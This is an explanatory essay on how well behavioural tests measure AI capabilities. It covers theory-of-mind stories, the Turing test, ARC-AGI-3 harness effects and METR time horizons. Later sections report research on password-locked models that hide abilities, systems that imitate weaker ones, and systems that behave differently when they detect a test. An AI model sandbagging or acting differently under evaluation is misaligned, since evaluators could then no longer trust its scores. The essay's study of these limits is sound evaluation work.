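Psychologists use stories about mistaken people to test whether children can work out what somebody else believes. In the original version, from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds in that study got it right, but 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

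Large language models can answer many stories of this kind, and some researchers took that as evidence that the models have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Tomer Ullman tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by altering the stories. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a person who reads the label believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but the GPT-3.5 model he tested still predicted that she would believe the label.

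One alteration can show that something is wrong without showing what the model is doing instead. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used a more systematic set of stories, which Trott and colleagues had written in 2023. In each of 12 stories, a character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character is either away during the move, and so has a false belief about where the object is, or watching, and so has a true one. The model then has to complete either "X thinks the book is in the …" or "X goes to get the book from the …". The stories also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so that a model can't do well by always choosing the last one mentioned. Each story has 16 versions, making 192 in all.

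Here is what four simple explanations predict that a model will answer:

| How the model chooses | Away, "thinks" | Away, "goes" | Watching, "thinks" | Watching, "goes" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows what the character saw | old place | old place | new place | new place | 100% |
| Always picks the old place | old place | old place | old place | old place | 50% |
| Always picks the new place | new place | new place | new place | new place | 50% |
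| Picks the old place after "thinks", otherwise the new one | old place | new place | old place | new place | 50% |

The first row gives the right answers. A tester who used only stories in which the character is away and the question says "thinks" would give full marks to three of these four models. The tester would need all four columns to tell the four models apart.

A real model may also mix methods. If it followed what the character saw in 70 per cent of stories and the word "thinks" in the rest, it would score 100, 70, 70 and 100 per cent in the four columns. Its average of 85 per cent would look respectable but hide the pattern.

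Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models released for anyone to run and found roughly this pattern. Replacing "thinks" with "goes" lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 1.11. This divides the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, by about three. A model that gets 80 per cent of the false-belief stories right with "thinks" has odds of 4 to 1. With "goes", its odds would fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 57 per cent right.

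When the character was watching, changing the word had the opposite effect. On the standard reading of the reported coefficients, it raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.07 − 1.11 = 0.96, which would take a model from 50 to 72 per cent correct.

Larger models did better on the false-belief stories but worse on the true-belief ones. Someone who looked only at the false-belief scores would have thought the models were getting steadily better at understanding other minds.

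Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that English speakers tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" when they doubt that Bo did, and otherwise say that Alex knows it. The word "thinks" may therefore make a model more likely to name a place where the object isn't. Relying on this word is a shortcut on the test, though it also reflects some knowledge of how people use language. Trott and colleagues found in later work that the wording affects human answers in a similar way, and people in their original study got only 83 per cent of the false-belief stories right.

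These results show that a good score on the usual version of the test overstates the models' grasp of what the characters saw. They don't show that the models have no such grasp, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues say so too. The models were open ones such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. The particular numbers may not hold for those stronger systems, but they too need to be tested on all four columns.

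### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game in its original form, with an interrogator, a person and a machine. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with the other two at once on a split screen for five minutes, then had to say which was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

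Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, the keyword program that Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. They told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some conditions they also told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows about internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Persona? | How often the interrogator took it for the human |
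|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama beat the 30 per cent success rate implied by Turing's prediction even without a persona. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, requiring that interrogators do no better than chance. Only GPT-4.5 and Llama with a persona met this standard.

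The test included ELIZA, a program from 1966, partly to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they had been guessing, they would have judged ELIZA to be the human, rather than the real person, half the time. They did so in almost a quarter of its games, so even a very simple system doesn't score zero on this test.

GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test, which is famous as a test of human-level intelligence. But it may have passed because the interrogators were judging style, and two features of the results support this explanation.

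Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 36 per cent of the time without a persona, and 73 per cent of the time when Jones and Bergen described a character for it to play. The model was no more intelligent with the persona, so the lower result understated how well it could pass for human. The higher result depended partly on a good choice of character, for which the people who wrote the prompt deserve some credit.

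The other is that 73 per cent is too high. Interrogators couldn't tell a perfect imitation from a person, so they would choose it half the time. If they choose the machine much more often, they must be relying on some feature that it has more of than the real people do. Interrogators mostly made small talk, asking about people's day, opinions and feelings, and a relaxed manner probably influenced their choices a lot.

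Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, not as a direct measure of intelligence. Their results are good evidence that a system can seem humanlike. This matters in practice because a system that can pass for a stranger in a five-minute chat could be used to deceive people.

In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria tested whether a machine still passes when the interrogator's job is made easier. They argued for longer conversations, experienced judges, and access to the internet and other AI systems. An off-the-shelf model could pass a simple version of the test but failed a more demanding one. This suggests that passing the short version depends a good deal on how little the interrogator can find out in the time. The result doesn't show how newer models, or models with a carefully written persona, would do in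 the harder version.

### Measuring validity across many tests

Designing separate experiments for every capability takes a lot of work. Psychologists also assess validity by checking how scores on many tests correlate. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). The two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.4 with the history quiz, they seem to have something mathematical in common. If all three correlations are 0.8, the tests may just be measuring general test-taking ability.

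Some AI tests lack even the first kind. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, looks at tests of whether a system can tell which words refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in a sentence about Robert going to school. Different tests of this ability rank the same models differently, partly because the tests' designers define the ability differently. A claim that one model is better at it than another may therefore depend on which test was used.

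Kearns takes this approach further with results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The starting point is a standard model from psychology:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one system's test scores, and f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities. L gives the weight of each capability in each score, and e is error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question. For example, a score on word problems might be 0.6 times the system's arithmetic plus 0.3 times its reading, plus some error. Nobody observes f or L directly, so a computer estimates them from the correlations between scores.

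When Kearns fitted this model to the puzzle scores, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size, since it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. It also looked like general intelligence, and an earlier study of language models had named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". His own version therefore lets size affect the capabilities, which in turn affect the scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This version has two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. A third, at 14 per cent, resembles a smaller factor from the first model.

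Kearns treats this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by leaving out size, but his results don't quite support that. He also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so it seems to be the curve that breaks up the general factor.

A more practical way to check the estimated capabilities is to use them to predict new results. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets of puzzles in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted set to estimate how those scores depended on the capabilities, then predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for his method, 1.473 for a rival method that also uses the other scores but ignores error in them, and 3.561 for predictions from model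 size alone.

Scores on some puzzles are therefore a useful guide to scores on others, and a much better one than model size alone. It is unclear whether Kearns's method improves on its closest rival, because the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single set of puzzles. All the puzzles are also multiple-choice and rather artificial, as Kearns acknowledges, so success at predicting one from another is a poor guide to how a model will do at open-ended work.

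Prediction can also test whether a construct is useful for describing a system at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do this for belief. In one of their three settings, they gave models a patient's details and asked, in 16 different ways, about the chance of kidney disease or whether to test for it. Suppose a model puts the chance at 60 per cent. If it acts on that belief, it should order a test when told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, because testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance is above a third.

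Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer the model's degree of belief about each case, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method also worked on kinds of instruction and subject matter that they had not used to fit it. Weaker models were much less consistent.

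This supports the claim that capable models act as if they had a stable estimate of the risk. It doesn't show that the estimate is good, or how the model arrived at it. A model that looked only at the patient's age could be just as consistent.

Clever Hans shows the limits of all these correlations. He did well at arithmetic, spelling, dates and music, so his success at one predicted his success at the others. His tests had excellent convergent validity, but only because they all let him see the questioner. A statistician might have wondered why he was equally good at everything, which is a failure of discriminant validity, but could have discovered the head movements only by changing the test conditions, not by studying his scores. Similarly, scores on a set of AI tests will agree closely if the tests all share a weakness that models can exploit, such as wrong options that are easy to spot.

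### Claiming less

One reply to these worries is that testers should claim less. Suppose a company wants a model to send customers' complaints to the right department. The company does not need to know whether the model understands the complaints. If the model correctly sorts a large random sample of them, the result supports the claim that it will correctly sort other complaints of the same kind, whatever mechanism it uses.

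The reply is correct but incomplete. The claim that a system "solves tasks of this kind" is about the distribution the tester sampled from. The claim that it "reasons" also implies that it will cope with tasks nobody sampled, as long as they call for reasoning, so this claim needs evidence against every shortcut that would fail on those tasks. Jones and Bergen's experiment fully supports the claim that GPT-4.5, with their prompt, could pass for human with students and online volunteers for five minutes, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the model thinks like a person.

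But a narrow claim still has to include the conditions as well as the tasks. The claim that Hans gives the right answers to simple sums is narrow enough to leave out thinking, and hundreds of demonstrations seemed to support it. It was true only if someone who knew the answer was standing where Hans could see them. He made no correct responses when the questioner was more than four and a half metres away, and he did worse as the light faded in the evening. He would have been little use for doing someone's accounts, because people who need a sum done don't usually know the answer already.

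## Does failure show that a capability is missing?

Pfungst concluded from a set of wrong answers that Clever Hans couldn't add. He had good reason to, because he had ruled out tiredness and could explain the horse's right answers without assuming it could do arithmetic. Someone who watches an AI system fail a test usually has less evidence that a capability is missing. The system may still have it, just as the multiplying box can still multiply when its child lock makes it show only zeros.

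### What tests can verify and what they can refute

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, worked out which requirements a tester can confirm or refute just by watching a system. They treat a system as the set of input-output pairs it could produce. An input may appear in several pairs, because a system may respond to it differently on different occasions. A tester's record is a sample from this set.

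An *obligation* requires that a system be able to produce certain behaviours. For example, a magic 8-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, might have to be able to show "ask again later". A system that meets an obligation will still meet it after gaining more behaviours. A *prohibition* requires that certain behaviours never occur, such as a bank's database recording a malformed payment, so removing behaviours from a system never makes it break one.

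Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that tests can verify obligations but never refute them, and that the reverse holds for prohibitions. The result excludes trivial requirements, which every system meets or none does. The proof uses an imaginary system that might give any output to any input. This system could have produced any record a tester collects, so she can't rule out that it is the one she is testing. It meets every obligation and breaks every prohibition, so no record can refute an obligation or verify a prohibition.

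| Claim about the box | What a test can show | What no test can show |
|---|---|---|
| It can output 782 for 23 × 34 | that the claim is true | that the claim is false |
| It cannot output 782 for 23 × 34 | that the claim is false | that the claim is true |
| It never gives a wrong product | that the claim is false | that the claim is true |

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, because programs have too many inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result is stronger, because it would hold even with infinitely many tests. They also point out that the reverse of Dijkstra's remark is true when the bug is a missing feature. One success shows that the feature is there, but after any number of failures it might still appear on another occasion.

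Engineers routinely reject products that fail tests. This is reasonable because they assume that the product always gives some output and that it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If the box is deterministic and shows 781 for 23 × 34, it will never show 782. But testing can't establish that the box is deterministic, because determinism means that it will never give a second answer to the same question. The engineer has to learn this in some other way.

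Inferring a missing capability from a failure is sensible for a coffee machine, which should produce coffee every time someone puts in a coin. Torabi Dashti and Basin contrast this with a slot machine that must be able to produce a winning combination, where even a thousand losing plays don't show that it can't. Language models are more like slot machines in this respect, because they usually pick their words partly at random.

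Repeated failure can still support a claim about how often a model succeeds. Suppose a tester asks a model the same question 300 times, in separate conversations, and it never answers correctly. If the trials are independent, the 3/n rule lets her say with 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time when asked in that way. This doesn't show that the model is unable to answer the question.

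The claim that a system can do something *reliably* also needs sampling. A single right answer verifies that the box can output 782, but a random number generator can output 782 too. Reliability depends on how often the system succeeds. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory leaves out frequencies, but Shieber's sampling calculation covers the frequency of success.

Even with good sampling, failure is harder to interpret than success. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a system has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. To show that a capability is missing, a tester would therefore have to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that might bring it out.

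### When the tester knows how many states there are

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a device has a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. After a tester has pressed buttons for an hour, it seems that 1 turns the light on and 0 turns it off. But another device could behave identically unless someone presses 1 four times in a row. However long she tests, some device with a longer trigger sequence would also fit everything she has seen. Outside knowledge can make the task of identifying the device finite.

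These devices differ in their number of states. A state is whatever a machine retains about past inputs that can affect its later outputs. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore founded the theory of experiments on such machines. Xie and Dang's *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* explains that if a tester knows the possible inputs and an upper limit on the number of states, and can reset the machine to its starting state, she can use tests to find a machine that will always behave in the same way.

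Suppose the machine has at most n states. The tester tries every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, resetting the machine before each one. Any two machines with at most n states that give the same outputs on all these sequences will give the same outputs on every input sequence, however long.

To see why, we can put the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, into one group. We then separate states that give different outputs for the same single input, then those that give different outputs for the same sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. If making the sequences one input longer splits no group, even longer sequences won't split any either. So each increase in length must create at least one new group until the splitting stops for good. We start with one group and can't end up with more than 2n, so the splitting stops after at most 2n − 1 steps.

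The tester needs to try 2^3 = 8 sequences if the two-button device has at most two states, and 2^9 = 512 if it has at most five. Those 512 sequences would reveal any hidden behaviour that a five-state device can have. After trying them all, the tester can say that the light will *never* behave in any other way.

Resetting a system between tests matters because one test can affect the next. *Empirical logic of finite automata* recounts Moore's observation that with some machines, checking one statement makes it impossible to check another. For example, if a safe jams after one wrong code, nobody can try a second. Starting a new conversation resets a language model, unless the system saves notes from one conversation to the next.

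The time needed for testing rises very quickly with the number of states. Suppose a lock opens only when someone enters the right 20 digits in order, and starts again after a mistake. It needs just 21 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20. But there are 10^20 possible codes, and trying them all at a billion a second would take up to 3,170 years. Until the tester enters the right code, the lock behaves exactly like a dummy keypad. Each wrong code rules out only one possible lock.

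If the lock opens whenever the *last* 20 digits entered are right, the tester can overlap the codes, using the end of one wrong code as the start of the next. She still needs about 10^20 key presses, compared with up to 20 times as many without overlapping.

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives worst-case figures for checking a system made of two linked machines. In an example with three inputs and 20 states, allowing for one additional state could multiply the amount of testing needed by about 3.5 billion. No black-box method can avoid this in the worst case, but the increase was far smaller in experiments on 600 such systems.

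Every real computer has finite memory, so the number of states it can be in is limited, but the limit is usually too large to help the tester. A thousand bits of memory, enough for about 125 typed characters, allow 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. Moore's approach therefore works for lifts and simple locks, but with AI systems the tester can try only a sample of inputs and has no guarantee about the rest.

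### How elicitation raises scores

Someone who knows the code to a keypad lock can show in 20 key presses that the lock opens, but a tester who doesn't know it could fail for centuries. AI models are rarely this extreme, but their scores also depend on how much effort a tester puts into elicitation, the search for conditions in which they perform better.

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to check whether a system that failed a task can do it. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 a character to play, its success rate in the Turing test doubled.

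Allowing more attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but may not be easy with legal advice.

A model can also use more **computing time**, for example by writing out more reasoning before it answers, or use **tools** such as a program that runs code. **Further training** changes the model itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two studies of hidden abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. In a 2025 study,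 Hofstätter and colleagues tried to recover suppressed abilities. Prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered one model's ability to write code, so a tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that this model couldn't write the code.

The harness, the software around the model, can matter as much as any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. Its score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, which puzzled the company because the model had already finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics.

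OpenAI staff reviewed how the model had played and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so it had to work out the game again every time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too.

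OpenAI then tested the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Because OpenAI wants its models to do well and recommends these settings to others, an independent check was useful.

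### One model with two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published such a comparison for a newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reported that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. Both sets of results came out on the same day and covered the same games, which ARC Prize keeps mostly private.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

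| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the effort setting did. With effort set to "none" in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

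Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, later explained that the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

Each score describes Astra together with a harness, the software that shows the model the screen and passes on its moves. The model can't play a game without a harness, so neither score describes the model alone. For someone deciding whether to use Astra in a particular product, the relevant score is the one from the harness most like that product.

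The 99.9 per cent score is the better guide to what Astra is capable of. The adapter lets Astra keep its own earlier reasoning, as OpenAI's models normally do and as human players do without special arrangements. It doesn't contain the rules of the games or suggest moves. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under these conditions is enough to show capability, so the 37 points Astra lost in the Standard harness don't show that it couldn't work out the games.

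The lower score does give some evidence of a narrower skill, deciding what to write down when everything else will be lost. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this, and it uses the Standard harness so that all companies' models face the same conditions. That is a reasonable purpose, but identical conditions can hamper some systems more than others, as Firestone warned.

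Giving a model tools makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools combined, and notes that its human testers had no such help. But Astra wrote the programs, so more of the result is due to the model than if the tester had supplied a ready-made tool, such as a maze solver.

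### Mahran's floor without a ceiling

Better elicitation can always reveal that an earlier score was too low. Mahran's October 2026 paper gives a mathematical reason why behaviour alone can't show that a score is the highest the system can achieve. The argument concerns a basic part of ability, telling things apart. If a system can't tell two inputs apart, it has to respond to both in the same way.

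Suppose a tester can distinguish red, yellow and blue cards, but not different shades of the same colour. She shows someone a card and asks for one that looks the same to her. Mahran calls this the echo test. Someone who can't distinguish red from yellow has to respond to both with the same card, and the tester will notice that it is wrong for one of them. Someone who can see a dozen shades may pass by treating all reds alike, but so may someone who sees only the tester's three colours, and she has no way to tell the two apart.

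A pass therefore shows that the examinee can draw at least every distinction that the tester can. It can't show that the examinee draws no others, because an examinee who draws more distinctions can behave like one who doesn't. Mahran proves that no other test the tester can grade would reveal more about what the examinee distinguishes. Asking harder questions doesn't help either. To learn more, the tester needs to be able to draw more distinctions herself or get help from someone who can.

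The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system carries nothing over from one question to the next. Any random number that affects its answer counts as part of the question.
- The tester tries every input within the range that her claim covers.
- For every kind of input she can distinguish, the system has some acceptable reply available.
- If she wants to infer from a failure that the system *can't* make a distinction, she must also assume that it is cooperative. A cooperative system knows what she can distinguish, and passes whenever its own perception allows.

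Mahran shows that if a system can make every distinction a weaker one makes, it could respond in a way that exactly copies the weaker system's behaviour. An evaluator relying on behaviour alone, however perceptive, could not then tell which of the two she was testing. An argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

Failure on the echo test also shouldn't be treated as a sign that a system is holding back. If the tester tries every input, an honest system that can't make some distinction is bound to fail, while a capable system can avoid failing if it knows which distinctions the tester can make. A detector that relied on failure would therefore flag the honest system and miss the capable one. Mahran recommends checking any method for detecting concealment on systems known to be honestly weak.

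Mahran's result shows that a suitable way of responding exists, but not how likely such imitation is. A real system would still have to find that way of responding and carry it out, which would require knowing which questions the weaker system gets wrong and what mistakes it makes. Most test failures have more ordinary explanations, such as an unclear prompt.

Behavioural tests set a lower bound on what a system can distinguish, which isn't the same as what it can do. A program that only returns its input gives a different output for every different input, but it can't do any other task. The more useful inference is that a system can't do a task that requires a distinction it doesn't make. If a faulty key sends a multiplying box the same signal for 3 and 8, the box must give the same answer to 2 × 3 and 2 × 8, so it can't get both right.

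### Systems that respond to signs of a test

A system may behave differently during a test without planning to imitate a weaker system. It may have learned to respond to something that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as tidy formatting or a multiple-choice layout. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what a tester can conclude in this case about the system's alignment, which here means whether it follows the intended rules in all situations, including untested ones.

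Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of possible interactions, that the systems under consideration may respond to a signal correlated with being tested, and that at least two of them behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test based on those interactions can determine which of these two systems the tester is examining.

The probability of any conversation in the test is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies. If two systems reply with the same probabilities throughout the test, each possible record is as likely with one system as with the other, so no rule for telling them apart from the record can do better than guessing.

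The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, and the argument would hold even for systems that ignored signs of testing. Those signs matter because they undermine the usual way of dealing with untested cases, which is to sample questions at random so that they resemble the ones users will ask. If a system responds to signs of testing, it can answer the same question differently in the test and in use, and a larger sample won't reveal the difference.

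Santos-Grueiro also sets a limit on how large the difference can be. Let Z be everything the system observes and R be whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, with the two equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about which it is. If V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any response, then

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)).

If the mutual information is 0.005, for example, V is at most √0.01, or 0.1. A system that does something in 2 per cent of tests could then do it in at most 12 per cent of ordinary use. So making tests look more like ordinary use helps. But 10 percentage points is a lot if the behaviour is dangerous, and it is hard to show that the mutual information is this low, because a tester who finds no telltale signs may have missed some.

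If a system can detect tests, this is a serious problem for claims about its dispositions. A system that never insults anyone in 1,000 test conversations might still insult users, because it may be more polite when it detects a test. Signs of a test may also lead a system to refuse or try less hard, which weakens claims that it lacks a capability.

Claims that a capability is *present* are much safer than claims that it is missing. Recognising a test can't help the box multiply two random 40-digit numbers if it has no way to multiply them. In Mahran's terms, a system can act only on distinctions that it makes, though it can ignore some of them. Success can still mislead a tester if answers have leaked or the grader is weak, as earlier examples showed, but these problems don't depend on whether the system recognises a test.

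If a system uses more of its ability in tests than in ordinary use, its test score would overstate how well it will serve its users. The score would still be a fair measure of what it can do.

### Evidence that a capability is absent

Failure can still be evidence that a capability is missing. We are confident that a pocket calculator can't write a sonnet, although nobody has tried every sequence of keys. The proofs show that behaviour alone can't give us certainty, but a tester can often gather strong evidence.

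A failure is stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability if a system with that capability would probably have succeeded. A tester can estimate this probability by trying her **elicitation** methods on systems that are known to have the capability but don't readily show it, such as models trained to show it only when given a password. Suppose her methods bring out the capability in nine out of ten of these systems, but fail on a new system that she thought was equally likely to have it or lack it. The chance that the new system has the capability then falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If her methods had worked on only five of the ten, it would fall only to about 33 per cent.

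Ten systems are a small sample, so her true success rate could be as low as 55 per cent, which would make the remaining chance about 31 per cent. The trained systems may also be easier to unlock than one that fails for some other reason.

Another protection is a wide **margin**. Suppose people would worry if a system could do half of a set of tasks, which is roughly how developers use capability thresholds in safety decisions. A score of 2 per cent after serious effort is then much more reassuring than 40 per cent. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. OpenAI's two settings roughly tripled Sol's score, but allowing for a threefold improvement might not be enough, because with effort set to low, Astra scored 5.6 times as high in the adapter as in the Standard harness.

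Failure on an easier task may be more convincing evidence that a capability is missing than a score far below the threshold on the harder task. If a system can't multiply two-digit numbers, despite good prompts and many attempts, a tester can be fairly sure that it can't multiply six-digit numbers, because it lacks something the harder task requires. This assumes that the system is trying, which the tester should check by mixing in other questions that it normally gets right, as Pfungst did with Hans.

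**Comparison with weaker systems** can show that something is wrong with a test. If a smaller model succeeds in the same set-up, a stronger model's failure probably comes from the conditions or from a lack of effort. Comparing a model's own scores across settings can help too. Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none but 17.5 per cent with effort set to low. A little reasoning is unlikely to make a model worse at understanding a game, so the lower score probably reflects some difficulty with the harness. OpenAI similarly began to doubt Sol's result because it didn't fit with what the model had done elsewhere.

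When a stronger system and weaker ones all fail a test, they may all lack the capability, or the same feature of the test may have caused all the failures. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Treating the two results as independent evidence that such models couldn't learn new games would count the effect of one harness twice.

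A claim that a system lacks a capability should therefore name the model, the tools and the tester's effort, and testers should check it again when any of these improves. Before ARC Prize launched its games in March 2026, its staff expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. In September, Astra used the adapter and needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

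## How are AI systems tested for capabilities?

ARC Prize compares AI systems with people by counting the actions each needs to finish a game. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research non-profit METR updates as new models come out, instead bases the comparison on how long tasks take a skilled person. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually needs much less time.

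### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 when it revised the measure in January (METR, 2026). Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. A long task might involve debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

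METR then pays contractors to do the tasks. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow worker has less effect than in an ordinary average. The contractors are new to each project, and METR thinks a professional who already knew the code would often be quicker.

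Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix any faults. Using separate tasks prevents METR from tuning the harness to those in the main test. METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One can write the curve as

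P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is ½ whatever b is. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 67 per cent chance on a one-hour task, 80 per cent on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task. Someone who needs it to succeed four times in five should give it only half-hour tasks.

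A model that succeeds half the time on average can have different success rates on individual tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

### When models outgrow the tasks

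In May 2026, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table compares this with METR's January results for older models and with the Claude Opus 4.6 figures in Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
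| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

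In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high.

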